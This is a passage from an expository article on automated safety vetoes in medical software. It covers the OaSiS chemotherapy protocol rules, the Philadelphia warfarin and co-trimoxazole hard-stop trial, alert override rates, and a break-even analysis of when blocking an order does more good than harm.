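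A defender of decision theory could reply that leaving out kidney damage is a mistake in the model, not in the theory. Safety rules have the same weakness, since a rule about kidney damage works only if someone has recorded that both drugs can cause it. However, a pharmacist can read and check the rule, and it requires no estimate of how likely the damage is. Without that estimate, though, the rule gives no way to judge when the risk is worth taking.

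Fox drew on the psychologist James Shanteau's work on what makes experts good at decisions. Among other things, experts know when to make exceptions to general rules, and they can think about how they are deciding. Fox wanted programs to have some of this ability, so that they could examine their options, data, assumptions and goals, and change them as circumstances change. Fox also wanted people to be able to find out why a program made an error and, where practical, a skilled supervisor to be able to override the program.

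Letting people override a safety bag's veto reduces the protection it gives, but if nobody can override it, its rules must have almost no exceptions. Railway rules come close to that standard, but medical rules often do not, and knowing the exceptions is part of a doctor's expertise.

### Guardians that monitor and intervene

By 2003, Fox and Thomson were proposing "guardian" functions for some clinical systems. These would monitor how people used the system and flag unusual or possibly harmful events. They could also intervene if a decision seemed inappropriate or if nobody had acted on a hazard.

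A safety bag only prevents dangerous movements. A medical guardian would also have to detect and act on neglected hazards, such as a serious infection for which a patient had not received an antibiotic.

Fox and Thomson wanted developers to look for such dangers before building the system, using a hazard and operability study. Developers would have to deal with each hazard they found in the design, and a written "safety case" would explain how they had done so. Fox and Thomson also suggested recording decisions and patient data, like an aircraft's black box. A hospital could use this record to work out how often a guardian's interventions were justified.

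Modgil and Fox, in *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, make the guardian a separate software agent that argues about safety with other medical agents. In this kind of reasoning, a proposal stands if the arguments for it survive the objections. For example, a treatment agent might propose gentamicin, and the guardian might object that it would add to the kidney damage from cisplatin. The treatment agent could then offer another antibiotic or argue that no other would work. The agents are meant to revise the plan together until it is safe.

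This makes it easier to allow for exceptions, but a guardian that accepts a bad argument will let a dangerous action through. Modgil and Fox used an invented medical scenario to develop the theory and work out the technical requirements, not to test whether the Guardian would protect patients.

### Cancer protocols as a source of safety rules

OaSiS came out of Fox's earlier project RED ("Rigorously Engineered Decisions"). The partners included Lloyd's Register of Shipping, which worked on assessing safety-critical software, and a firm of solicitors interested in legal liability. *OaSiS* (Hammond, 1994) describes a program that helped cancer specialists follow treatment protocols. It was written in the logic language Prolog and had a highly graphical interface.

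Doctors did not know the best treatment for many cancers, so they entered patients in trials that compared combinations of surgery, radiotherapy and drugs. Each trial had a detailed plan, called a protocol. Hammond, Harris and colleagues reported in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (1994) that a clinic might use as many as 40 protocols of 30 to 50 pages each, or up to 2,000 pages in total.

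Mistakes in chemotherapy could be fatal because it suppresses the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Too few white cells can lead to life-threatening infection, and too few platelets to life-threatening bleeding. The most effective dose against the tumour is usually close to the dose that endangers the patient. A lower dose is not a safe default either, because the cancer may grow.

Hammond and colleagues studied many written protocols and talked to clinical and pharmacy staff. They then turned the safety advice they found into general rules and described four of them in detail.

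| Rule | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P | A necessary action has a potentially hazardous effect. Another action helps to avoid that effect and is compatible with the plan. | Add the protective action |
| W | A necessary action has a potentially hazardous effect if someone carries it out incorrectly. | Warn the user |
| AE | A necessary action has a potentially hazardous effect. A second action would make that effect worse or more likely, and has an alternative without the effect. | Avoid the second action during the first |
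| RE | A second action would make a necessary action less effective. The second action is unnecessary or has an alternative. | Avoid the second action during the first |

A general rule such as AE saves developers from checking every pair of drugs by hand, and two hundred drugs make 19,900 pairs. The developers record the effects of each drug once, and the program finds the dangerous pairs. If those records are right, the program may catch a combination that nobody had thought of. A later European Union project, listed in the EU research database CORDIS, planned to use rules of this kind against hazards that designers could not foresee.

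### Protecting the patient without blocking treatment

Rule P keeps the hazardous treatment and adds something to make it safer. For example, the cancer drug methotrexate suppresses the bone marrow, which is hazardous, so a protocol that requires it meets the rule's first condition. Folinic acid reduces the damage, so the program recommends adding it if it is compatible with the rest of the plan. Compatibility matters because a protective drug could cancel out the cancer treatment.

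Hammond and colleagues give two other examples. Extra fluid before chemotherapy helps prevent dehydration from vomiting, and preventive antibiotics help avoid infection when the marrow is suppressed. The antibiotics resemble a hedge because the patient receives them before anyone knows whether an infection will develop. But P does not compare the benefit of the protective action with its drawbacks. An antibiotic that prevented very few infections and caused frequent side effects could still satisfy the rule as written.

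Rule W covers treatments that are dangerous when staff give them incorrectly. Adriamycin must not leak out of the vein into the surrounding tissue. Staff must infuse piroxantrone slowly because of the risk of major seizures, and carmustine can cause blindness if they inject it into the carotid artery in the neck. They must shake one hormone drug thoroughly before use, but must not shake GM-CSF, a drug that stimulates white blood cell production.

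In all these cases the patient needs the drug, and the danger comes from how someone prepares or gives it, so a warning makes more sense than a veto. However, Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that a highly trained clinician might find automatically generated safety advice patronising.

### Blocking an action that has an alternative

AE and RE block actions, but only under conditions that protect the patient's access to treatment. OaSiS let doctors change its recommended plan. It was meant to check each change and replace any it found unsuitable with a safer alternative.

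One example for AE is the combination of cisplatin and gentamicin. A patient receiving cisplatin as a necessary part of a protocol develops an infection, and the doctor adds gentamicin. Cisplatin can damage the kidneys, and gentamicin makes this more likely. If another antibiotic would treat the infection without harming the kidneys, all the conditions hold and the rule blocks gentamicin.

Now suppose the laboratory finds that only gentamicin works against the bacterium. The danger to the kidneys is the same, but the last condition is no longer met, so AE no longer blocks the drug. Gentamicin is now a necessary part of the plan, so P can apply, and the program can look for a compatible action that limits the damage, such as giving more fluid. AE therefore has the same avoidability condition as the cancer-treatment rule that Lucas reproduces.

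As written, AE requires only that the alternative lack the particular harmful effect, so it does not guarantee a good substitute. Another antibiotic might spare the kidneys but work less well against the infection, or cause a different kind of harm. MYCIN handled this better in one respect, because any replacement still had to cover all the most likely organisms. A stricter version of AE would require the alternative to do the same job about as well without a comparable hazard.

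RE concerns treatments that interfere with each other. Aspirin makes the cancer drug interferon alfa-2a less effective, whereas indomethacin does not. If a patient on interferon takes aspirin for pain, indomethacin may be a suitable alternative, and RE blocks aspirin. But if the patient takes aspirin to prevent another heart attack, indomethacin is no substitute. Aspirin might then be necessary and irreplaceable, in which case RE would allow it. To apply the rule correctly, the program needs information about why the patient takes aspirin.

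Sometimes the repair is only a change of timing. Food greatly reduces the absorption of didanosine, an HIV drug, so patients should take it on an empty stomach and eat at another time.

RE blocks an unnecessary action that weakens a needed treatment, even when the action has no alternative. AE has no clause for unnecessary actions. Taken literally, it would allow an unnecessary drug that worsened kidney damage if no other drug could replace it. A designer could close this gap by counting "give nothing" as an alternative whenever the drug is unnecessary.

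Some of the rules are more useful to the people who design a trial than to those who treat the patients. For example, Taxol goes before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. The protocol's designers can fix the order once, so that no doctor has to remember it. *Safety reasoning in medical decision support* (Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt, 1996) describes reusing the OaSiS rules to help generate safety clauses during trial design.

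Protocols can also forbid too much caution. One ruled out a raised level of bilirubin, a substance that the liver clears from the blood, as a reason to reduce the dose of the cancer drug etoposide, even though a smaller dose might seem a sensible compromise. Hammond and colleagues had not yet decided how to represent such instructions. Their four main rules could not do so because they cover harmful actions, and this instruction concerns a bad reason for reducing treatment.

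### Adding time, permission and obligation

In the first version of OaSiS, AE and RE worked as constraints on a database of treatment decisions. The program could reject a doctor's change if it broke a constraint. This was a reasonable start, but it did not represent the order of events or distinguish allowed actions from required ones.

AE prohibits one action during another, but doctors should avoid gentamicin immediately after cisplatin as well as during it. The program must therefore account for when the patient received cisplatin and how long the restriction lasts.

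Hammond and colleagues were experimenting with a modal logic, which adds operators to ordinary statements to express ideas such as possibility or obligation. In their version, a statement could mark an action as recommended, safe, authorised, obligatory or preferable to another action. It could also give the interval during which an action took place or a condition was true.

These labels can apply in different combinations. For instance, treating an infection may be obligatory because the patient has very few white cells. Gentamicin may be an authorised treatment but unsafe for the next few days, and another antibiotic may be preferable. A program that recorded only "allowed" or "blocked" could stop gentamicin without recording that the patient still needed treatment.

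The logic treats an action as a move from one state of the world to another, so the program can reconsider what is safe after each treatment. Statements about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation can be translated into first-order logic, which has standard reasoning methods, but statements about obligation and preference generally cannot. Expressing that a drug was unsafe at a given time was therefore easier than reasoning about which replacement was best.

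### Evaluation and adoption

Hammond and colleagues expected a preliminary field evaluation of OaSiS in a cancer clinic to begin shortly after their 1994 paper, but there seem to be no published results from it. Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt still described OaSiS as a prototype in 1996. A longer 1994 paper, *Safety and decision support in oncology*, analyses the safety issues in designing the prototype.

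The main support for the rules is therefore that they came from real protocols and from people who worked with them. They probably address real hazards, but this doesn't show how well they would work in a clinic. To apply the break-even test, a hospital would need to know how many of the blocked drugs would have caused harm and how well the alternatives worked. It would also need to check how often the program wrongly concluded that an alternative existed, since AE depends on that judgement.

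In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Fox said that his attempts to get active safety management into commercial systems had been less successful than he wanted. He had assumed that AI researchers would accept a duty of care like that of drug companies, but he now thought this was naive. Commercial suppliers had concentrated on winning and keeping customers, so he expected the industry would need regulation.

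Railway suppliers faced stronger pressure over safety than developers of clinical decision support did. Kantz and Koza write that ELEKTRA has two channels because interlocking systems must meet stringent safety requirements. In 2003, Fox and Thomson could find no generally accepted safety standards for clinical decision support.

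## The Philadelphia trials: blocking a dangerous drug combination

OaSiS seems never to have had a published trial, but another veto on drug treatment was tested in a randomised one. In August 2006 a team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania set the ordering software at two Philadelphia hospitals to stop clinicians from giving a patient warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (co-trimoxazole). The block changed prescribing far more than the hospitals' usual safeguard did. Six months later the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients had gone without a drug they needed.

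### Why some patients need both drugs

Warfarin slows clotting by interfering with vitamin K. Too little risks clots and too much causes bleeding, so doctors adjust the dose using a blood test, the INR, which rises as the blood clots more slowly. The usual target is between 2 and 3. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways co-trimoxazole probably strengthens warfarin's effect. It inhibits the liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it disturbs the gut bacteria that produce vitamin K.

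Several large studies link the combination to serious bleeding. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, summarises one that followed 134,637 warfarin users aged 66 or over. Those hospitalised with bleeding from the stomach or upper gut were nearly four times as likely as the comparison patients to have received co-trimoxazole. The risk takes several days to peak. In another study that Vega and colleagues review, the odds ratio for bleeding was 1.46 in the first five days after the antibiotic, 2.54 in days six to ten and 2.04 in days 11 to 15. It then fell close to one, meaning little or no extra risk.

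The contraindication is relative, because some patients still need both drugs. Co-trimoxazole is the treatment of choice for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a fungal lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immunity, including many with HIV. BMJ Best Practice advises doctors to start treatment as soon as they suspect the disease, before tests confirm it. Co-trimoxazole can also prevent the infection in people at high risk. If such a patient also has an artificial heart valve or a recent clot, stopping warfarin may be dangerous too. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, about 300 patients a year were still receiving both drugs in 2010, and Strom thought this was sometimes justified.

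### The alert and the telephone call

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the message that appeared when a clinician ordered the combination. The message described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, co-trimoxazole. A clinician ordering warfarin for a patient already on co-trimoxazole was to stop the co-trimoxazole, and the software would then accept the warfarin. A clinician ordering co-trimoxazole for a patient who urgently needed it was to contact the hospital pharmacy for instructions.

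Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacist, which bypassed the software altogether, or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which required no call. They used the second route only seven times, perhaps partly because the message mentioned only the pharmacy.

Strom's team called this a "nearly hard stop" because a clinician could get past it, but only by a deliberately inconvenient method. It still met the usual definition of a hard stop.

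Clinicians in the control group saw no block. If they ordered both drugs, a pharmacist telephoned to warn them about bleeding, which was already the hospital's normal practice. The trial therefore compared a hard stop with a conversation with a pharmacist. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes the comparison as a less stringent warning, which could give the impression that it was a soft stop.

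The team randomised clinicians, not patients. Reports differ on the number of clinicians because, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 1,981 were eligible and 1,971 entered the final analysis. The final analysis included 985 clinicians in the alert group and 986 in the control group, nearly all of them resident physicians. Only 55 clinicians in the alert group triggered an alert, for 52 patients, and 45 in the control group would have triggered one, for 44 patients.

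### How far the block changed prescribing

Strom's team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not re-order the triggering drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the alert group gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, where the software recorded when an alert would have appeared, the desired response occurred in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). The adjusted odds ratio for re-ordering was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

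The odds of re-ordering were 88% lower, though Strom and Schinnar describe this as an 88% lower likelihood. The share of cases in which clinicians re-ordered fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%, which is still a large effect for an on-screen message.

The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed when the trial ended. Clinicians may have become used to the message or learned quicker ways past it. Over several years, such a block could lose much of its benefit while still causing most of the inconvenience.

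The ten-minute limit also makes the result harder to interpret. If a pharmacist took half an hour to telephone, any change to the prescription would have come after the window had closed, so the measure may understate the effect of the calls. It may also understate the effect of the block. HealthExec reports that 78 of the 83 re-orders in the alert group were for warfarin. Some of the clinicians who re-ordered it may have followed the instructions by stopping co-trimoxazole first, but the definition, taken literally, would count them as failures.

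### The four delays

The ethics board originally rejected the study because its members thought the block was so sure to work that it would be wrong to withhold it from the control group, even though those patients would get the hospital's normal care. The board eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended consequences.

The checks found four patients in the alert group whose treatment the block had probably or definitely disrupted:

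- One patient waited three days for co-trimoxazole.
- A critically ill patient did not receive co-trimoxazole that should have been given to prevent infection.
- One patient's warfarin was a day late.
- Another patient's warfarin was three days late.

The researchers reviewed the four patients' records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial on 13 February 2007, a few weeks early.

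Finding no injuries among 52 patients is only weak reassurance, because the true injury rate could still be as high as about 6%. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wrote an editorial accompanying the trial. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that Bates was especially concerned about delays in giving co-trimoxazole, because it is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that going without it was riskier for these patients than taking it with warfarin.

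Strom thought the delays probably happened because clinicians got distracted partway through and never called the pharmacist. If so, the block was fail-safe only when clinicians finished the procedure. When they didn't, the patient was left without the second drug, and nothing in the procedure made anyone go back to the order.

The instructions may have made matters worse. Their only advice was to stop co-trimoxazole, which left no option for a clinician ordering warfarin for a patient who needed to stay on the antibiotic. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

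### A weaker alert on a different combination

The same team also tested a milder alert, on orders for warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, which are painkillers such as ibuprofen that can themselves cause bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,963 clinicians between August 2006 and December 2007. According to the trial's registration on Veeva, the new alert asked the clinician for a "reason for override", which makes it a soft stop. Clinicians in the control group saw the commercial software's passive message.

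| | Co-trimoxazole trial | Anti-inflammatory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Alert tested | Blocks the order | Requires a response |
| Control group | Call from a pharmacist | Passive message |
| Desired responses, alert group | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Desired responses, control group | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio for undesired ordering | 0.12 (0.045 to 0.33) | 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) |

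Strom and colleagues concluded that requiring a response had no effect beyond that of the passive message. The confidence interval excludes an effect as large as that of the block, but it includes a reduction of almost a third in the odds of undesired ordering, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Clinicians may respond only to hard stops, but the two trials can't establish this because they differed in the drugs as well as in the alerts. A clinician may have several antibiotics to choose from and fewer good painkillers, or may take one kind of bleeding risk more seriously than the other. The control groups also had different safeguards. A fair test of the type of alert alone would randomise clinicians to a hard stop or a soft stop for the same two drugs.

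### Whether the block did more good than harm

The co-trimoxazole trial is good evidence that a block can delay needed treatment. It does not show that this block did more harm than good, because the researchers did not measure the bleeding it prevented. The registration, copied in MedPath's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, lists orders for both drugs together, delayed co-trimoxazole and accidental stopping of warfarin as outcomes, but not bleeding. Strom and Schinnar were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

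Under the break-even test, blocking is worthwhile if q, the share of blocked orders that would have done net harm, is greater than B/(B + H). *Serious Bleeding Events due to Warfarin and Antibiotic Co-prescription* (Lane, Zeringue and McDonald, 2014), a study of US veterans on warfarin, provides figures for a rough estimate of q. Of the 8,194 patients who took an antibiotic with a low risk of interaction, 36 (0.44%) had a bleeding event within 30 days. Co-trimoxazole was associated with about twice the risk of serious bleeding (hazard ratio 2.09). Applying that ratio to 0.44% gives about five extra bleeds per 1,000 patients, so q is about 0.5%. The block would then break even if a serious bleed were about 200 times as bad as losing the benefit of an average harmless order.

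That ratio is easy to meet for a patient with a bladder infection who can take another equally effective antibiotic, because the block then does almost no harm. It is very hard to meet for a patient with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, who would lose the best treatment for a disease that can kill. A single break-even figure for the drug combination averages over these two patients and is accurate for neither. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant patient, where the harm is severe and a delay in treating acne matters little.

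In the trial, the alert produced the desired response 44 percentage points more often than the telephone calls did. If that difference applied to patients as well as to alerts, the block kept about 23 of the 52 patients off the combination. At five bleeds per 1,000, this would prevent about 0.11 serious bleeds and cause four delays, or about 36 delays for every bleed prevented. Hospital patients are often sicker than people taking warfarin at home, and if the combination were ten times as dangerous for them, there would be three or four delays per bleed prevented. That might be acceptable if each delay meant getting warfarin a day late, but it would be much harder to defend if each meant three days without treatment for pneumonia.

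The extra bleeding is uncertain, partly because the infection may contribute to it. Clark, Delate and colleagues (2014) found that acute respiratory infections raised the risk of an excessive INR even without antibiotics, and that most patients whose warfarin treatment had been stable had no clinically relevant rise after taking an antibiotic. Switching drugs may not remove the danger. Pulse reports a study of 38,762 older warfarin users in which the odds ratio for bleeding was 2.70 with co-trimoxazole, 2.45 with cephalosporins and 1.92 with penicillins. However, the study that NEJM Clinician summarises found no significant link between amoxicillin, a penicillin, and bleeding. If the substitute is nearly as risky as the blocked drug, the block prevents fewer bleeds than we would expect from Lane and colleagues' figures.

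To settle the question, a hospital would need to count serious bleeds in both groups for about a month after each order. It would also need to record how many blocked patients had a good substitute, how much harm each delay did, and how many similar delays occurred in the control group, since a pharmacist's call could also lead a clinician to drop a needed drug. Strom and Schinnar give no count of those control-group delays. The trial would also have to be larger, because at the veterans' level of risk, detecting a halving of serious bleeds would take about 4,600 patients in each group, even if the block worked every time.

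### Building the alert around the reason for treatment

After the trial, Strom suggested making the block easier to override for patients with HIV and other conditions that urgently require both drugs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Unintended consequences of Health IT*. The original exemption covered preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia but not treating it, so clinicians had to call the pharmacy in the more urgent case. A better alert would ask why the patient needs the antibiotic and allow both uses immediately. Some clinicians might give a false reason to save time, but a pharmacist could check the exempted orders afterwards.

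In *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, Malone, Horn and colleagues set out a decision table that could replace the flat prohibition. Under the table, the clinician should use another antibiotic if one is suitable. Otherwise, the clinician should consider lowering the warfarin dose by 10% to 25% in advance and testing the INR more often. The table also marks patients over 65 as higher risk. A program that used the table would block co-trimoxazole only for patients with an alternative and would protect the rest in other ways, much as the rules in OaSiS did.

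However, the table lists levofloxacin among the safer alternatives and cites Lane and colleagues, who classed that drug as high-risk and found a hazard ratio of 1.77. A program that followed the table could replace one risky antibiotic with another.

The odds of bleeding are highest from about the sixth day, whereas a serious infection needs treatment at once. The software could therefore also avoid delays by releasing the first doses and automatically asking a pharmacist to review the case the same day. If the clinician got distracted, the patient would have both drugs for a few hours instead of missing one of them for days. This would be too lenient for a patient who was already bleeding or had a very high INR, so the software would need to check for both conditions first.

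Closer monitoring might prevent some of the bleeding. Lane and colleagues found that patients who had an INR test three to 14 days after starting the second drug had a 39% lower hazard of serious bleeding. The true effect may be smaller, because a patient who bled in the first few days could not have a later routine test. Koplan, Brush and colleagues (2012), in *“Stealth” Alerts to Improve Warfarin Monitoring When Initiating Interacting Medications*, tried to increase such testing without interrupting prescribing. When a doctor ordered a drug that might interact with warfarin, the software alerted a central team that managed warfarin treatment instead of alerting the doctor. Cardiovascular Business' *Stealth alerts increase monitoring of patients on warfarin* reports that monitoring increased.

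## Everyday prescribing alerts: when a block is justified

The Philadelphia trial tested one rule on one pair of drugs. An ordinary hospital ordering system applies many such rules to every prescription, and most of these rules produce soft stops, which clinicians usually override. Hard stops make sense for a much smaller group of orders, where the action is extremely dangerous or the patient loses almost nothing if the software blocks it.

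### How the software generates an alert

The software uses a knowledge base of drug interactions, maximum doses, and drugs to avoid in patients with particular allergies or diseases. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares it with the knowledge base and the patient's record, and displays a message if it finds a match. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) describes a test in which US hospitals enter orders for imaginary patients to see which warnings appear. A good system should warn about a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, for example, or about certain beta-blockers for a patient with asthma.

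A rule can match a prescription even when the patient is unlikely to be harmed. If a drug combination injures one patient in 200 and the rule fires every time, 199 of every 200 alerts will be for patients who would not have been injured. The rule may also leave out details that a doctor would use to judge the risk, such as how long the treatment will last or whether the patient has taken both drugs before. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most alerts in one customised system were correct in content but many were not relevant to the patient.

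Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts from 5.1 million drug orders at two hospitals in Riyadh. Four in five warned of a duplicate drug, and ordinary prescribing triggered some of these. For example, a doctor ordering nine milligrams of warfarin may have to combine several tablet strengths, which the software can treat as duplicates.

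### Why clinicians override alerts

Doctors at the two hospitals overrode 95.2% of the alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates of 46.2% to 96.2%. More recent papers give similar figures, although they often draw on older studies. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) puts the rate for allergy alerts in hospitals above 90%, and *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts.

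These override rates are less alarming because reviewers who check the patients' records often agree with the doctor. In the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers approved of 63% to 100% of overrides for allergy alerts, 44% to 89% for dose alerts and 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Doctors most often explained an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

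In Riyadh, two pharmacists judged 79% of 307 overrides appropriate. They sampled similar numbers of most alert types, so this figure does not represent the hospitals' alerts as a whole. They approved of 86.5% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but only 43.2% of those of "new drug allergy" alerts. Five studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase.

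Alert fatigue occurs when people stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss alerts that could prevent harm. At one large health system cited in the *Qualitative Study*, 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is less than five seconds per alert, too little time to check a patient's record. When doctors in Riyadh typed a reason for an override, 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

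An override may also reveal a faulty rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert about checking patients' medicines on hospital admission that also fired when outpatient staff opened a record.

A correct alert can influence a doctor even when the doctor dismisses it. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analysed a randomised trial of an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode the alert 59.6% of the time and put it off until the next visit another 14.6%. Yet 49.9% of patients in the alert group received care that matched the recommendations, compared with 34.6% of the control group, and the alert significantly improved blood pressure. Many doctors seem to have closed the alert and acted on it later.

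### Vincristine and the strongest case for a block

Vincristine is a cancer drug that staff must give into a vein. Some patients also need other cancer drugs injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. If someone injects vincristine there by mistake, the patient almost always dies over days or weeks, and no treatment can reverse the damage.

No patient benefits from vincristine in the spinal canal, so the benefit B in the break-even test is zero. A block therefore passes the test no matter how rare the mistake is, and the patient can still receive the drug through a vein. The Leapfrog Group recommends a hard stop for this error, but warns that very few contraindications justify one. Its other example of a justified hard stop is for prescribing the migraine drug sumatriptan with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, a type of antidepressant. For warfarin with co-trimoxazole, the combination in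 the Philadelphia trial, it recommends an alert but not a hard stop.

Ordering software can block an order for the wrong route, but it cannot stop someone from injecting a correctly ordered drug into the wrong place. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) has therefore argued since 2001 that pharmacies should supply vincristine in small infusion bags, which staff are unlikely to mistake for a syringe meant for the spine. ISMP knows of more than 140 deaths from accidental spinal injection by syringe, but of no wrong-route errors with the bags.

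Those counts do not adjust for the number of doses given by each method, but the bag is such a simple barrier that it probably explains much of the difference. Hospitals were slow to adopt it. According to *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities*, a 2012 survey suggested that only about half of US cancer treatment sites either used the bags or confirmed, before releasing vincristine, that the patient's spinal injection was finished. The US drug regulator later asked Pfizer, the manufacturer, to remove syringe instructions from the product information.

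The case for blocking vincristine orders applies only to the route by which the drug is given. The Riyadh hospitals had a soft stop for vincristine doses, and doctors overrode it 16 times out of 17. The pharmacists checked 11 of these alerts and found that only five had followed the software's own rules. They approved of seven of the overrides. A hard stop based on the same dose rule could have delayed cancer treatment for patients whose doses were correct.

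### Blocking duplicate tests

Blocks can also work well when the danger is small, provided that the patient loses very little by being refused the order. At the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, a committee identified over 1,200 laboratory tests that patients did not need more than once a day. According to Physician's Weekly, the hospital had found that a pop-up alone did not work because doctors clicked through it without reading it. The hospital then blocked duplicate orders unless the doctor telephoned the laboratory.

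In its first two years, the block stopped 11,790 duplicate tests and saved $183,586, with no reports of harm, according to results reproduced by IVTEAM, a website on intravenous care. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, point out that the savings figure leaves out the time doctors spent telephoning. They also report that doctors lifted only 3% of the blocks, which works out to about 365 calls. At five minutes each, the calls would have taken around 30 hours over two years, too little to change the conclusion.

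*Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared the block with an alert that doctors could dismiss without giving a reason. The block was effective 92.3% of the time and saved $16.08 per alert, compared with 42.6% and $3.52 for the dismissible alert. Procop told Maguire in *Today's Hospitalist* that the clinic's regional hospitals still used the weaker alert. Many doctors there were in private practice and might hand written orders to a clerk, who would then be caught between the doctor and the block.

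Duplicate tests are good candidates for a block because the doctor usually has a result from the same day and can telephone to request an exception. Exceptions can be common among the orders that doctors insist on. *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* describes an alert that prevented 99 repeat genetic tests, which are rarely needed because inherited genes do not change. Doctors overrode the alert seven times, and in five of those cases the test had changed since the patient last had it.

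A hospital may not need to interrupt staff to reduce duplicate test orders. Horng and colleagues put a red outline around the checkbox of any test that staff had already ordered during the same emergency visit. Unintended duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49%, but duplicate drug orders did not change significantly. The study counted only duplicates that someone later cancelled, so it does not show how many unnecessary tests went ahead.

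### Reviews of hard stops and other alerts

A 2018 systematic review by Powers and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* concluded that hard stops usually improved the care they targeted but could also delay treatment or lead clinicians to work around them. Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger (2020), in *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, distinguish restrictive hard stops, which prevent the order, from interruptive ones, which only require a response. Samal and colleagues call their blood pressure alert a hard stop in this second sense, but by the usual definition it was a soft stop because doctors could dismiss it.

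Later studies of diagnostic testing also favour blocks. After a hospital combined an alert with a hard stop on a costly panel of tests for gut infections, the share of inappropriate tests fell from 21.5% to 4.9% and total testing fell by 46% (Medical Xpress, 2019). ACP's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) summarises a study of 15 US hospitals in which hard and soft stops reduced testing for the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* in patients who had already had the test or had recently taken laxatives. Both results are weak evidence about blocking treatment, where a delay can do more harm.

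The evidence on prescribing is broader but weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts of all kinds, and 58 found an improvement in prescribing. These were eight of the 13 randomised trials and 50 of the 56 studies with other designs. Only 12 of those 56 allowed for seasonal changes, so some of the apparent benefit may have had other causes. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes. Seven found a benefit, and one found a rise in infections after surgery.

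### The break-even test when clinicians can override

The original break-even test depends on q, the harmful share of blocked orders, and on the harm H and benefit B. If clinicians can override the block, the test needs three more quantities. Let r be the chance that a clinician overrides a correct block, w the chance that a clinician overrides a wrong one, and D the harm from delay when a good order goes ahead late.

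The block prevents harm only when it is right and the clinician heeds it, so the average gain per blocked order is q(1 − r)H. It costs patients something in two ways, because some good orders never go ahead and others go ahead late. Blocking is better when

q(1 − r)H > (1 − q)[(1 − w)B + wD].

If nobody can override the block, r and w are both zero and the formula becomes the original test. If clinicians override every wrong block and no right ones, the only loss is from delay, and the break-even value of q falls to D/(D + H).

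Suppose a hospital blocks a drug combination unless the doctor calls a pharmacist. The rule blocks 100 orders on a general ward and 100 in intensive care. In each group, 10 orders would do 10 units of harm each, and 90 would bring 2 units of benefit each. Doctors override 20% of the correct blocks and 80% of the wrong ones. The groups differ only in the harm from delay, which is 0.25 units on the ward and 1.5 in intensive care.

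| | General ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (8 harmful orders stopped) | 80 | 80 |
| Benefit lost (18 good orders dropped) | 36 | 36 |
| Harm from delay (72 good orders late) | 18 | 108 |
| Net result | +26 | −64 |

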